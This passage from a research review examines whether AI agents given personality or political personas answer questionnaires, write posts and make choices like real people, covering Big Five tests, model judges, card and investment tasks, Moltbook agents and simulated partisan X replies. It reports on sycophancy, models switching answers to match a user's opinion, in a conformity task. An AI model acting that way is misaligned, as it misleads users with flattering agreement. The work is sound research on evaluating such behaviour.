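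They then gave the best of the five inventories they had assessed to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in scores. Four of the five traits were also almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92 between them, whereas in people the five are largely separate. Zierahn and colleagues conclude that the scores do not measure anything equivalent to human personality. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) is more positive. It reports that repeated tests give stable information about which model is answering, though the profile changes with the language of the test. These findings are compatible, because a consistent tendency to choose high numbers is also stable information about a model.

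For personas, the merging of traits would matter most if a prompt about one trait also changed the others. Serapio-García and colleagues found only limited signs of this. When they used prompts to change other traits in one of the Flan-PaLM models, its openness score stayed near 3, although its conscientiousness and neuroticism scores moved somewhat.

Comparing models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, Zierahn and colleagues also found that the training shifted scores toward socially desirable traits. In people, social-desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. This finding applies more directly to personas, because an assistant with this bias should be easy to make kind and organised but hard to make cruel or careless.

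Kao and Volkova (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting*, found roughly this pattern in six smaller models. Each persona was a single sentence, such as "You have Low Agreeableness", and answered a 50-item questionnaire 100 times. Models prompted for high agreeableness scored between 4.42 and 5.00 on that trait. When prompted for low agreeableness, Claude 3 Haiku still scored 3.39, above the midpoint. Models with this prompt often did not agree with the item "Insult people". Gemma 2 never agreed with it in 100 runs and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite agreed in only 5, though GPT-4o Mini agreed in 99. Cho and Cheong found something similar for neuroticism in the older Alpaca-7B, which scored 2.73 when prompted for maximum neuroticism, lower than its 3.01 without a persona.

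However, Kao and Volkova's standard is strict. They counted every answer of 3 or more as a failure under a "low" prompt, but plenty of disagreeable people would deny that they insult others. The scores of 5.00 are at least as suspicious as those failures if personas are meant to answer like real people. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite averaged 5.00 for high extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, which means it gave the most extreme answer to practically every item in every run, and few real people with high scores do that.

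### When the prompt contains the answer

The biggest weakness of all these tests is that the prompt and the questionnaire use nearly the same words. Suppose the persona of the 45-year-old woman from the opening includes "You are extremely talkative", and the questionnaire includes the real BFI item "I see myself as someone who is talkative". The model only has to match the words to answer 5, and we learn nothing from the answer about how she would reply to her neighbour. Rewording the item helps little, since a language model can easily connect "talkative" with "I am the life of the party". Serapio-García and colleagues built this overlap into their experiments by matching their adjectives to the 30 facets that the IPIP-NEO measures and then scoring the personas with the IPIP-NEO.

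A crude program could pass such a test. It would need only a list of synonyms and opposites for each adjective, and it would answer 5 when an item contains a synonym and 1 when it contains an opposite. Its answers would be reliable, its scores on two questionnaires would agree, and its traits would stay separate. If the list linked "antagonistic" with anger and fighting, its scores would also show the right relation to aggression. But the program couldn't write a post. High scores on all of these checks are therefore compatible with a model that only matches questionnaire items to the words in its prompt.

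*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) tests how much obvious wording affects scores by rewriting 84 items from the BFI and a values questionnaire to hide what each one measures. "Is talkative", for example, became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The rewritten questionnaires agreed better on average with a second test whose items give fewer clues, which suggests that recognisable wording had distorted the original scores. Models may also have seen the standard items during training, so *FATE-5* (2026), which describes a method for setting trait levels, uses one inventory for training and a different one for evaluation, and adds a test in dialogue.

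Because a model can match questionnaire items to words in its prompt, failures are more informative than successes. We learn very little when a model endorses "talkative" after reading "talkative" in its prompt. But if a model with a "low agreeableness" prompt won't endorse "Insult people", something has overridden a plain instruction.

### Posts and stories

Trait prompts also change free text, where the model has no questionnaire item to match to the prompt. Serapio-García and colleagues had the largest model of each family write social media updates for 2,250 personas, 450 for each trait, and scored the updates with Apply Magic Sauce, a research tool that estimates personality from text. The average rank correlation between the trait level in the prompt and the level measured in the updates ranged from 0.68 for Flan-PaLM 540B to 0.82 for GPT-4o. The weakest result was 0.47, for openness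 in Flan-PaLM. These results are much better evidence than questionnaire answers, because the model had to turn an adjective into sentences about someone's day.

The personas' questionnaire scores also predicted the personality expressed in their updates, with an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.38 for people. Serapio-García and colleagues treat the higher correlation as a success, but it may be a fault in a simulation. Their personas were spread evenly over nine levels, including both extremes, which inflates the correlation. The vocabulary also looks like caricature. The most frequent words in Flan-PaLM's updates included "happy", "relaxing" and "wonderful" at the lowest level of neuroticism, and "hate", "depressed" and "stressed" at the highest. Some updates by personas with very low openness expressed conservative political views, which is unsurprising because the adjectives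 for low openness included "socially conservative". A researcher who wants to vary personality and party separately would have to leave such words out of the prompts.

Jiang and colleagues asked their personas for a personal story of about 800 words and told them not to mention their traits. GPT-3.5 mentioned them anyway in 97 percent of its stories, and GPT-4 in 32 percent. So wording from the prompt can appear in free text as well, and a scoring program that counts trait words may be counting words repeated from the prompt.

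The researchers compared the stories with essays by people who had rated their own personalities, counting words in categories such as anxiety, friendship and achievement. In the human essays, 31 categories were related to conscientiousness. GPT-4's stories reproduced 11 of these relations, and GPT-3.5's reproduced one. For extraversion, GPT-3.5 reproduced 16 of 18 relations and GPT-4 reproduced 10. Conscientious personas in both models used more words about achievement, but conscientious essay writers did not. This looks like a stereotype of conscientious people. However, some differences may arise because writing a story is a different task from writing an essay.

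Human readers recognised extraversion much better than other traits. Five people read each of 32 GPT-4 stories, chosen because they did not explicitly mention traits, and rated the writer's personality. Individual readers were right about extraversion 68 percent of the time, but only about half the time for the other traits, which is close to guessing. Majority votes were right 84 percent of the time for extraversion and 69 percent for agreeableness. Readers' ratings of the remaining traits correlated weakly with the personas' questionnaire scores (0.22 to 0.26), so the stories contained some trace of them. When readers knew that an AI had written the stories, the correlation for extraversion fell from 0.64 to 0.42.

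These are results for GPT-4 as it was in 2023, and newer models may well write more recognisable characters. But the gap between the questionnaire and the readers is instructive. Openness was the trait with the largest difference on GPT-4's questionnaires, at 6.3 standard deviations, and readers could barely detect it in the stories. (What agents choose to do is a further question, since a persona can sound reckless without taking risks.)

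### Model judges

Human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers often have another language model rate the text. A typical instruction, from *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), names a Big Five trait and asks for a rating from 1 to 5 of how strongly the response reflects it. On the 32 stories, GPT-4 identified extraversion with 97 percent accuracy, far above any individual human reader. It also gave GPT-4's stories almost full marks for quality, with a likeability rating of 4.84 compared with 3.74 from people. If the rating model associates extraversion with the same features as the writing model, it may recognise the trait more easily than people do, and its accuracy would then overstate what human readers would notice.

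Older language models struggled to judge personality from conversations. Cho and Cheong asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-Chat which of two agents in a dialogue showed more of a trait, or whether they were equal. The models were right 35 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. But the agents' trait levels were set at random, so many pairs may have differed too little for anyone to tell.

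Judges have since become very good at easy cases. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, paired replies written to show a particular trait with either the right description or a wrong one. When the wrong description was the opposite of the right one, such as low instead of high agreeableness, GPT-5.4 ranked the right match higher in 98.5 percent of comparisons. With near misses, such as a reply written for high extraversion paired with a description of high agreeableness, it did so in 79 percent. On a stricter measure, which requires every comparison in a group to be right, GPT-5.4 scored 45 percent on the near misses, Gemini 3 Flash 41 percent and DeepSeek-V3.2 27 percent.

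Some near misses may be fair matches, because a lively, sociable reply can also be agreeable. Still, a high extraversion rating from such a judge may mean only that the text is warm and fluent. Li and colleagues got better results by having the judge separately assess a reply's purpose, its attitude toward the other person and its style. With this method, the much weaker Qwen2.5 reached 68 percent on the strict measure.

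Model judges can also agree with a model's self-description more than people do. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), 151 people and a panel of three recent models rated replies from 25 models that had no personas. They rated habits such as caution and wordiness instead of the Big Five. People and model judges agreed moderately, with an average correlation of 0.51. The model judges relied heavily on length when rating wordiness. Their ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people.

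On responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, the models' questionnaire answers correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. This is suggestive at most, because it rests on 25 models and a single test that only just reached significance. If it holds up, a study could find that a persona's questionnaire answers agree well with a model judge's ratings even though they don't agree with human readers' ratings. Adding more model judges wouldn't reveal the problem if they all have the same bias. Having people rate some of the text would, and Contreras needed only 300 samples for that.

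## Do personality prompts change what an agent chooses to do?

To test whether a personality prompt changes an agent's choices as well as its words, researchers use behavioural tasks, which score only what the agent does. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave both questionnaires and tasks to 12 models trained to follow instructions. Six were small models (1.5 to 8 billion weights) from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. The other six were Llama 3.3 (70B), Llama 3.1 (405B), Qwen2.5 (72B), Qwen3 (235B), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

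### Four tasks borrowed from psychology

In the card task, a player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards bring rewards and bad ones bring penalties, so turning over more cards counts as taking more risk. In the implicit-bias task, the model matches names typical of two social groups, such as Black and white people, with words like "good" and "bad".

The honesty task consists of factual questions, half of them about invented things. The model rates its confidence when it answers and again when it reviews the answer. Two scores measure how well the first rating matches the model's accuracy and how well the two ratings agree.

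The conformity task gives the model a moral dilemma that has no correct answer. After the model chooses, it receives the same dilemma again, preceded by a user's conflicting opinion. The score records whether the model switches its answer. AI researchers call this kind of switching sycophancy.

In the first experiment, the models had no trait personas. Each model ran 27 times, three times for each combination of three general system prompts (such as "You are a helpful assistant") and three levels of randomness in word choice. Han and colleagues then tested whether runs with higher trait scores also differed in behaviour, and whether they differed in the same direction as in people. For example, extraverted people tend to take more risks, so runs with higher extraversion scores should turn over more cards.

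About 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent went in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Across all links, significant or not, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the human direction 64 percent of the time, GPT-4o 68 percent and Qwen3 235B 82 percent. Only the Qwen3 figure was reliably better than chance.

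These numbers are limited evidence about personas, because nobody had told the models to be anyone in particular. The 27 runs of one model differ only by chance and in the general system prompt. This is a bit like giving one woman a questionnaire 27 times and checking whether she gambles more on the days when she scores slightly higher on extraversion. The human findings come from comparing different people, whose scores differ far more.

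### Adding a personality

The second experiment did use trait prompts. Han and colleagues wrote personas for agreeableness, which should increase sycophancy, and for self-regulation (self-control and persistence toward goals), which should reduce risk-taking. They worded each persona in three ways taken from earlier research and compared these versions with the default prompts.

They used an agent's score to predict whether it had the persona, which is the reverse of the usual direction. The coefficient $\beta$ is the change in the log-odds of having the persona for each standard deviation increase in the score. For self-reported agreeableness, $\beta$ was 3.95. Since $e^{3.95} \approx 52$, a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the agent had the agreeable persona by about 52. For sycophancy, $\beta$ was 0.03, which multiplies the odds by only 1.03 and is statistically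 indistinguishable from zero.

The three ways of writing the prompt gave coefficients of 3.6 to 4.4 for self-reported agreeableness and −0.05 to 0.32 for sycophancy. The self-regulation persona had coefficients of 2.2 to 2.9 on the self-regulation questionnaire and −0.14 to 0.20 on the card task. None of the card-task coefficients was significant. The persona also raised conscientiousness scores, even more clearly than self-regulation scores, and lowered agreeableness and openness scores.

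The prompts had a large effect on the questionnaires and little or none on the choices, but the contrast is less sharp than it looks. These coefficients measure how cleanly a score separates runs with the persona from runs without it, and the human standard is low. If half the runs had the persona, and having it correlated with behaviour at 0.20, $\beta$ would be only about 0.4. The highest value for sycophancy, 0.32, isn't far below that, though the effect was slightly negative when the prompt was written another way.

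Han and colleagues also compared the agreeable persona with a default assistant. They found that training models as assistants makes their self-reports more agreeable, so an agreeable persona pushes the model in a direction it has already gone. Comparing an agreeable persona with a quarrelsome one would have been a better test of steerability.

The version of *The Personality Illusion* presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, has the same abstract and conclusions. Its summary for lay readers mentions 18 models, which is the total when the six versions without assistant training, which Han and colleagues used only for questionnaires, are included. The summary describes the effect of personality prompts on behaviour as "much weaker" than their effect on self-reports, which is fair given the numbers.

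### Is the Big Five too broad?

Kocielnik and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, later asked whether the questionnaire was the problem. They compared the Big Five with the Theory of Planned Behavior from social psychology, in which the best predictor of an action is a person's intention to perform that particular action. That intention depends on the person's attitude to the action, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. A Big Five item might cover the model's caution in general, while the corresponding Planned Behavior item covers its intention to turn cards over carefully in this card game.

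The 11 models included Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B. The tasks were versions of the same four. In some runs, the model did the task in the same conversation as the questionnaire, and in others it did the task in a new conversation with no record of it. The model was never asked to act consistently with its answers.

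Each specific questionnaire came in two versions with opposite policies. For the conformity task, one version was about relying on independent judgement and the other was about deferring when uncertain. Each correlation within a model uses about 54 observations, from 27 combinations of settings and two policies. The table gives the averages across models. The last column shows how well a model's behaviour in one arrangement predicted its behaviour in the other.

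| Task | Questionnaire and behaviour, same conversation | Questionnaire and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one arrangement and the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Conformity | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Cards | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For the three volitional tasks, in which people can deliberately control what they do, the mean correlation within one conversation was 0.40, close to the figure of about 0.47 for people's intentions. The correlation was negative for implicit bias, which is supposed to escape deliberate control. Runs with a stronger stated intention to avoid bias tended to have more stereotyped answers.

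The averages don't show how much the models differed. Claude Haiku 4.5's mean correlation was 0.75, counting the bias task in the direction the theory predicts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was −0.53.

The Big Five did much worse under the same conditions. Kocielnik and colleagues chose two relevant traits for each task, which gives 11 × 4 × 2 = 88 correlations. Only 3 were significant, and only 1 of those was in the expected direction.

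To judge whether 3 is a low number, suppose that every true correlation were 0.20, the rough human figure for a broad trait and a specific act. On the scale that statisticians use to test correlations, Fisher's z, 0.20 becomes 0.203, and the standard error with 54 independent observations is $1/\sqrt{54-3} \approx 0.14$. The expected test statistic, and the chance that it passes the usual threshold of 1.96, are then

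$$\frac{0.203}{0.14} \approx 1.45, \qquad P(Z > 1.96 - 1.45) \approx 0.305$$

About 27 of the 88 correlations should therefore have been significant, nearly all of them in the expected direction. The result looks more like what we would expect if every true correlation were zero, in which case about 4 would be significant by chance.

The 54 observations probably aren't independent, since they come from 27 settings, each used twice, and a general personality questionnaire doesn't change with the policy. But even if they contain only as much information as 27 independent observations, about 15 correlations should be significant in a test that allows for this.

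The assumption of 0.20 is more doubtful than the arithmetic. These runs also had no personas, so they again compare a model with itself, and its traits may have varied too little for any link to appear. Kocielnik and colleagues reply that the Big Five scores were about as reliable as people's. This is true of their runs with personas, where average internal consistency was 0.79 to 0.86. In the runs without personas, which produced the 88 correlations, it was only 0.24 for extraversion and 0.61 to 0.72 for the other traits, partly because GPT-4o mini gave nearly the same answers every time. Noise in the questionnaire may therefore have hidden part of any link. The experiment does establish that Big Five scores poorly predict what an unprompted model will do.

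### The questionnaire as a prompt

Sycophancy shows most clearly that some correlations between questionnaire answers and behaviour depended on the questionnaire staying in the conversation. After answering questions about independent judgement, the models never gave in to the conflicting opinion in 99.7 percent of runs. Without the questionnaire, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1, which had resisted almost completely, switched 75 to 100 percent of the time. Asking the models about a policy had worked much like telling them to follow it. When the questionnaire and the behaviour test were in separate conversations, only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, showed a reliably positive correlation overall.

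This matters for anyone who checks agents with a personality questionnaire before a simulation. If the questions and answers stay in an agent's memory, they may act as part of its persona prompt and change what it does later. Running the questionnaire on a copy of the agent would be safer.

Kocielnik and colleagues also tested 30 short personas that differed in occupation, background and personality. With these personas, self-reports became more repeatable between conversations in 75 percent of model-task combinations, but the link between self-report and behaviour did not return in any model that had lost it. The correlation went from −0.07 to 0.09 for sycophancy and fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty.

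They conclude that customised agents may describe themselves very differently without acting differently. The difference in self-descriptions is well supported, but the correlations don't show that behaviour stayed the same, because self-report and behaviour can be weakly linked even when behaviour changes. For example, a persona could make an agent turn over fewer cards without changing its stated intentions.

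In their card task with personas, differences between models accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in the number of cards. The 30 personas and chance together can account for only the remaining fifth, so the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of persona. For sycophancy, differences between models accounted for only 16 percent of the variation, but the remaining 84 percent includes both persona effects and chance, which the figures don't separate.

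### An investment game

A simulated investment task gave a much more favourable result. In *Do LLM Personas Dream of Bull Markets?*, Borman, Pizzato and colleagues (2024) ran 243 personas on GPT-4, one for each combination of low, medium and high levels of the Big Five traits. Each persona had $1,000 to invest in one of five invented companies. Before deciding, it could look into each company up to five times, by independent research or by talking to an expert. The prompt only counted these attempts and gave no information about the companies, so that descriptions could not influence the choice.

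The companies differed in return and in the chance of losing the whole investment. Diamond offered 5 percent with a 10 percent risk, Platinum 35 percent with a 30 percent risk, and Emerald 89 percent with a 50 percent risk. All three have the same expected value per dollar:

$$0.9 \times 1.05 = 0.7 \times 1.35 = 0.5 \times 1.89 = 0.945$$

A choice among them therefore depends on attitude to risk and not on skill at arithmetic. The other two were worse bets with an extra attraction. Ruby was eco-conscious, and Sapphire was developing new technology. (Every option loses money on average, and the persona could not keep its cash, which is what a careful person might have preferred.)

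All five traits had the expected effect on the riskiness of the final investment and on the preference for independent research over consulting an expert. Open and extraverted personas more often chose one of the two riskiest companies, and conscientious, agreeable and neurotic ones did so less often. Four traits also had the expected effect on impulsiveness, measured by how little research personas did before deciding, but neuroticism did not. Most highly neurotic personas made fewer than 5 of the 25 possible enquiries, although research on people suggests that anxious people take longer to decide. Interest in the eco-conscious company matched expectations less well.

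That makes 14 correct directions out of 15 for the first three behaviours, where guessing would give 7 or 8. The personas also did better in the game than in a survey about the same behaviours, where only three traits had the expected relation to risk. So the personas probably didn't succeed by matching survey questions to remembered research findings.

No people played this game, so Borman and colleagues could compare only the direction of each effect with earlier research, not its size. They also had some freedom in choosing the expected directions. For example, the research they cite links openness to more sensation-seeking, but they predicted that openness would make behaviour less impulsive because their measure also rewards curiosity.

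The prompt didn't state which company a neurotic person would choose, so GPT-4 had to infer this from the trait. But the prompt did instruct it to make sure that "all actions taken align with these personality traits" and to consider every aspect of the personality when deciding.

This probably explains much of the disagreement with Han and colleagues, who described a character in their prompts but didn't explicitly tell the model to express it in each choice. They also compared one pole of a trait with the default, while Borman and colleagues compared low with high. The link between anxiety and financial caution is also easier to guess than a link between agreeableness and changing one's mind about a moral dilemma. The experiments also used different models, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed. Many social simulations tell agents to act in character, so the investment prompt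 is not unusual, but its results show what a model can do when told to consider personality, not what it does by default.

### Thirteen agents on a live network

Wilson and colleagues, at Columbia University, studied the question outside controlled tasks, with 13 agents on Moltbook. Four had custom personality files, four had the default file but a different model, four had different operating rules, and one was a control with default settings on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table compares the personality agents with the control and shows what each file contains about writing.

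| Agent | Instruction in its file | Words per post or comment | Question marks per 100 sentences | Contradicting phrases per 100 sentences | Communities used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Prefer one precise sentence to a paragraph; never ask questions | 9 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Mirror | Adopt the tone and words of others | 84 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Control | (default file) | 92 | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| Contrarian | Play devil's advocate; explain every disagreement | 122 | 23 | 33 | 7 |
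| Explainer | Unpack ideas fully; use examples and numbered steps | 261 | 6 | 11 | 9 |

The range from 9 to 261 words is very wide, and it arose on a busy public platform, which shows that a personality file can keep its influence outside the laboratory. But the files prescribe much of what the table measures, including Oracle's short posts and Explainer's long ones. Contrarian's high score for contradiction is also unsurprising. That measure is crude because it counts words such as "but" and "actually" whether or not the agent is disagreeing.

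Changing the model also had a considerable effect on length. With the default personality, the agent on Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 216 words and the one on GPT 5.4 averaged 96. Mirror and Contrarian were both closer in length to the control than the Opus agent was. Personality files did produce the widest spread, as Wilson and colleagues say, but that spread came from two files with explicit instructions about length.

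The number of communities is a more interesting outcome because none of the four personality files sets it. Wilson and colleagues suggest that Oracle and Mirror used few communities because they were introverted. But they rate Mirror as highly extraverted on the Big Five while assigning it an introverted Myers-Briggs type (a popular personality classification), and its file includes instructions to post frequently and responsively. Their explanation fits only one of the two labels, so it is weak support for an effect of personality.

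A more basic limit is that each condition had only one agent. About 400 sessions per agent give a fairly precise average for that agent, but the sessions share a history. If Mirror happened to get friendly replies in one community on the first day, it may have stayed there all week. A second Mirror with the same file might have used four communities or ten, and without one we can't tell how much two identical agents differ. This matters a lot for a difference between 4 communities and 8, but hardly at all for one between word counts of 9 and 261.

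### Do stated opinions predict a conversation?

An agent's opinion on a specific subject might predict its choices better than broad traits do. Mooney, Woldense and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025), using nine small open models (0.6 to 12 billion weights) from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They gave each agent an age, gender, region, type of neighbourhood and level of education. They also told some agents to take a position.

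Before any conversation, each agent rated its preference from 1 to 5 on one of nine topics, which ranged from taxes to Coca-Cola versus Pepsi. As a measure of openness, it also answered nine yes-or-no questions about how easily other people change its mind. The researchers then paired the agents for a discussion. Another model, Qwen3-32B, rated how much each pair agreed at the end, also from 1 to 5.

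Pairs of agents generally agreed less when their preferences were further apart. In Gemma 3 12B, average agreement fell from 3.76 for pairs with the same preference to 1.90 for pairs at opposite ends of the scale. Five of the nine models passed the test for this effect, and in seven, pairs with higher openness scores agreed more. A specific opinion given in one conversation can therefore predict behaviour in another. For agents told to take a side, this is partly because the same prompt produces both the rating and the argument.

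Every model failed the same two of the four finer tests, and only one model passed each of the other two. In Gemma 3 12B, telling both agents to hold a firm position raised agreement by 0.48 among pairs that already thought alike, as expected, but it also raised agreement by 0.20 among pairs with opposite views. Among the opposed pairs, the least open agents agreed the most. Two agents that both strongly liked something reached an agreement score of about 4.8, while two that both strongly disliked it reached only 2.6.

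Mooney and colleagues conclude that the agents are not behaviourally coherent, even when their individual answers look human. The result for opposed pairs is hard to dismiss and fits assistants' tendency to accommodate whoever they are talking to. Other tests are more debatable. One requires that agreement between pairs with identical preferences not differ significantly between mild and contentious topics. Real people might well fail this test, since two people who both choose 4 for lower taxes can still quarrel about which taxes to cut. The low score for shared dislikes may also come partly from the judge, if it misclassifies two agents complaining about the same thing as disagreeing. No human pairs took part, so the study compares the agents with psychological theories rather than observed conversations. All nine models are far smaller than current leading ones.

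### Obeying, writing in a style and generalising

These experiments measure three effects that are easy to confuse. The first is that an agent may behave as instructed, as Oracle did by asking no questions. But agents don't always follow instructions. In their operating rules for an agent called Ghost, Wilson and colleagues instructed it to prefer short responses and to be careful about joining new communities. They also switched off its memory. Ghost averaged 93 words, one more than the control, and posted in 11 communities, more than any other agent. A preference in a long list of rules evidently affects behaviour less than a sentence that defines who the agent is.

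A prompt may also give an agent a writing style. If the prompt includes a description such as "blunt" or "anxious", the model writes like such a person, even on subjects the prompt doesn't mention. Trait prompts do this well, but style can also affect measures meant to capture behaviour, such as a count of contradicting phrases on Moltbook and perhaps a model judge's rating of how far two agents agree.

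It is harder for a model to generalise from a trait to a choice the prompt doesn't mention. For example, a persona described only as neurotic would have to pick the safer company, or one described as self-controlled would have to stop turning over cards sooner. The investment game is the best evidence that a model can generalise this way when the prompt tells it to. The card and conformity tasks suggest that it often doesn't when the prompt only describes the character, at least in models up to 2025.

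An experiment could separate the three effects using the 45-year-old woman from the opening, who is "blunt and quick to argue". Suppose she finds her neighbour's car blocking the pavement and must either report it to the council or leave it, with no text to write. A harsh reply to him about the cycle lane would be less useful because it could come from obedience or style. The prompt doesn't mention parking offences. Researchers could run several hundred agents with her description and several hundred with "warm and trusting" in its place, on a few different models, and compare how often they report the car. Half of the prompts in each group could add that all actions should fit the personality, which would show how much of any difference depends on that sentence. Giving the same choice to real people who have taken a personality questionnaire would show whether the difference is about the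 right size.

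## Does an agent given a political leaning post like a real partisan?

Most of the behavioural tasks had no human results to compare with. Political posts are easier to check because real partisans' posts, and the posts they were answering, are public. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, used posts from X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 US presidential election. They built an agent for each of 1,186 users and had it answer the same tweets the user had answered, so every generated reply can be compared with a human one.

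Nudo and colleagues ran the agents on a large and a small model from each of three families: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 (4.3B), Mistral 123B and 7B, and DeepSeek V3 (671B) and V2 (7B). They published the journal version in January 2026, but none of these models is current. The agents wrote single replies and never received an answer, so the study can't show how they would behave in a longer argument.

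A program labelled 50 of each user's tweets as pro-Republican (+1), pro-Democratic (−1) or neutral (0) and averaged the labels. Nudo and colleagues counted users with an average above 0.25 as Republican, those below −0.25 as Democratic and the rest as neutral. The same program labelled the replies.

### A score or thirty tweets

One version of the prompt contained only the user's average score, such as −0.64, and a short explanation of the scale. Values near −1 meant support for Kamala Harris or Joe Biden, and values near 1 meant support for Trump. The other version instead contained the user's name, biography and 30 past tweets. Both included an instruction to reply in at most 100 characters.

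Given only the score, DeepSeek V3 wrote pro-Republican replies for Republican users about 45 percent of the time. With the 30 tweets, it did so 95 percent of the time, but the share of neutral replies it wrote for neutral users fell from 71 percent to 13 percent.

The rise to 95 percent does not look like a success when we compare it with what people wrote. The shares in this table come from the reply counts that Nudo and colleagues report. The agents are those with 30 tweets in the prompt.

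| Who wrote the replies | Pro-Democratic | Neutral | Pro-Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real users | 20% | 48% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42% | 36% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 | 62% | 18% | 20% |
| Mistral 123B | 61% | 13% | 26% |
| Mistral 7B | 65% | 7% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63% | 8% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V2 | 60% | 13% | 27% |

Nearly half of the human replies took no explicit side, even though everyone was discussing an election. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to that share.

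Some of the "neutral" users may have had a political leaning. The program labels a tweet as neutral if it contains no phrase that openly supports a party or candidate. A complaint that petrol was half the price four years ago would count as neutral, though most readers would guess which side it came from. A model given 30 such tweets may infer the same leaning and write a reply that openly supports Trump. That reply would match the user's politics but misrepresent how the user posts, because the user only hinted at them.

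The 45 percent figure should also be interpreted with some care, because the analysis counts a user with a score of 0.3 as Republican, while the prompt describes 0 as neutral and 1 as right-leaning. An agent that takes 0.3 literally should write many neutral replies.

### A consistency score that can be too high

Nudo and colleagues summarise all this in a measure they call ideological consistency. Let $C$ be the user's category (−1, 0 or 1) and $s_k$ the label of reply $k$. Over $R$ replies, the consistency is

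$$\mathcal{C} = 1 - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{R}\frac{|C - s_k|}{2}$$

For a right-leaning user, a pro-Republican reply costs nothing, a neutral one costs 0.5 and a pro-Democratic one costs 1. Suppose that such a person writes six partisan replies, three neutral ones and one that favours the other side. The score is

$$1 - \frac{6 \times 0 + 3 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 1}{10} = 0.75$$

An agent meant to stand in for this person should score 0.75, even though the name of the measure suggests that higher is better. An agent that writes ten partisan replies scores 1.0, and any score above 0.75 is a sign of caricature. The agent is too mild if it scores below 0.75.

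The score hides some differences. A person with five partisan and five neutral replies also gets 0.75, so an agent can match someone's score with a different mix of replies. Neutral users can't score below 0.5, because a partisan reply in either direction still scores 0.5. For a neutral user, a score of 0.6 means that 80 percent of the replies were partisan.

When the prompt contained only the score, most agents for Republican users, except Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral 123B, were less consistent than the real users, so they were too mild. With the 30 tweets, Mistral 123B and DeepSeek V3 became much more consistent than the real users, and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the human level.

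The measure also doesn't capture whether a reply makes sense. In one published example, a tweet attacked people who refuse to vote for Biden. The real user replied with a warning to think before voting for Biden. The agent, running on the smaller Google model, began with "Exactly!", as if it agreed with the tweet, and then called Biden a menace. The agent matched the user's politics but, unlike the user, misread the conversation.

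### Emojis, hashtags and insults

The agents also used far more of the symbols people associate with partisan tweets. The next table covers replies the program labelled pro-Democratic.

| Who wrote the replies | With an emoji | With a hashtag |
|---|---|---|
| The real users | 13% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, score only | 15% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 30 tweets | 32% | 13% |
| Mistral 123B, score only | 26% | 34% |
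| Mistral 123B, 30 tweets | 51% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3, score only | 39% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3, 30 tweets | 66% | 71% |

Nudo and colleagues write that the inflation is strongest when the prompt contains past tweets. That is true of emojis in these three models, but only Mistral used more hashtags with the tweets than without them. Adding the user's real tweets brought the other two models' hashtag use closer to the human level, though DeepSeek's started very far from it.

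The excess was greatest for some of the most stereotypical symbols. DeepSeek V3 used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as real users did, and tags such as #MAGA and #kamalaharris2024 up to 10 to 15 times as often. It used a few insulting tags, including #oldmantrump, slightly less than people did. In all the models, wording was more varied than people's over a few tweets but more repetitive over a large collection. Someone who reads only a few of an agent's replies could therefore easily miss this repetition.

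Nudo and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective API, a tool that scores comments from 0 to 1 for how rude or disrespectful they are. About 5 percent of human replies scored above 0.6. Agents given only a political score rarely wrote anything that toxic. Agents also given the 30 tweets did so more often, and those using the two Google models exceeded the human rate.

The researchers also ranked each reply's toxicity against the 30 tweets in its prompt. Another tweet by the same user would be more toxic than all 30 about one time in 31. The Google models' replies were more toxic than all 30 much more often than that, and most of the other models' replies also tended to fall in the more toxic half of the user's range. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which best matched people's political consistency, was among the worst at matching their toxicity.

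### Measuring caricature without human data

Few researchers have a real reply to compare with every generated one. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, developed a way to detect caricature from the model's output alone. They define a caricature as an exaggeration of certain characteristics that set a group apart. An agent that makes every conservative talk constantly about guns might be a caricature. One that makes every conservative talk about stamp collecting would be inaccurate but not a caricature, because stamp collecting doesn't distinguish conservatives from other people.

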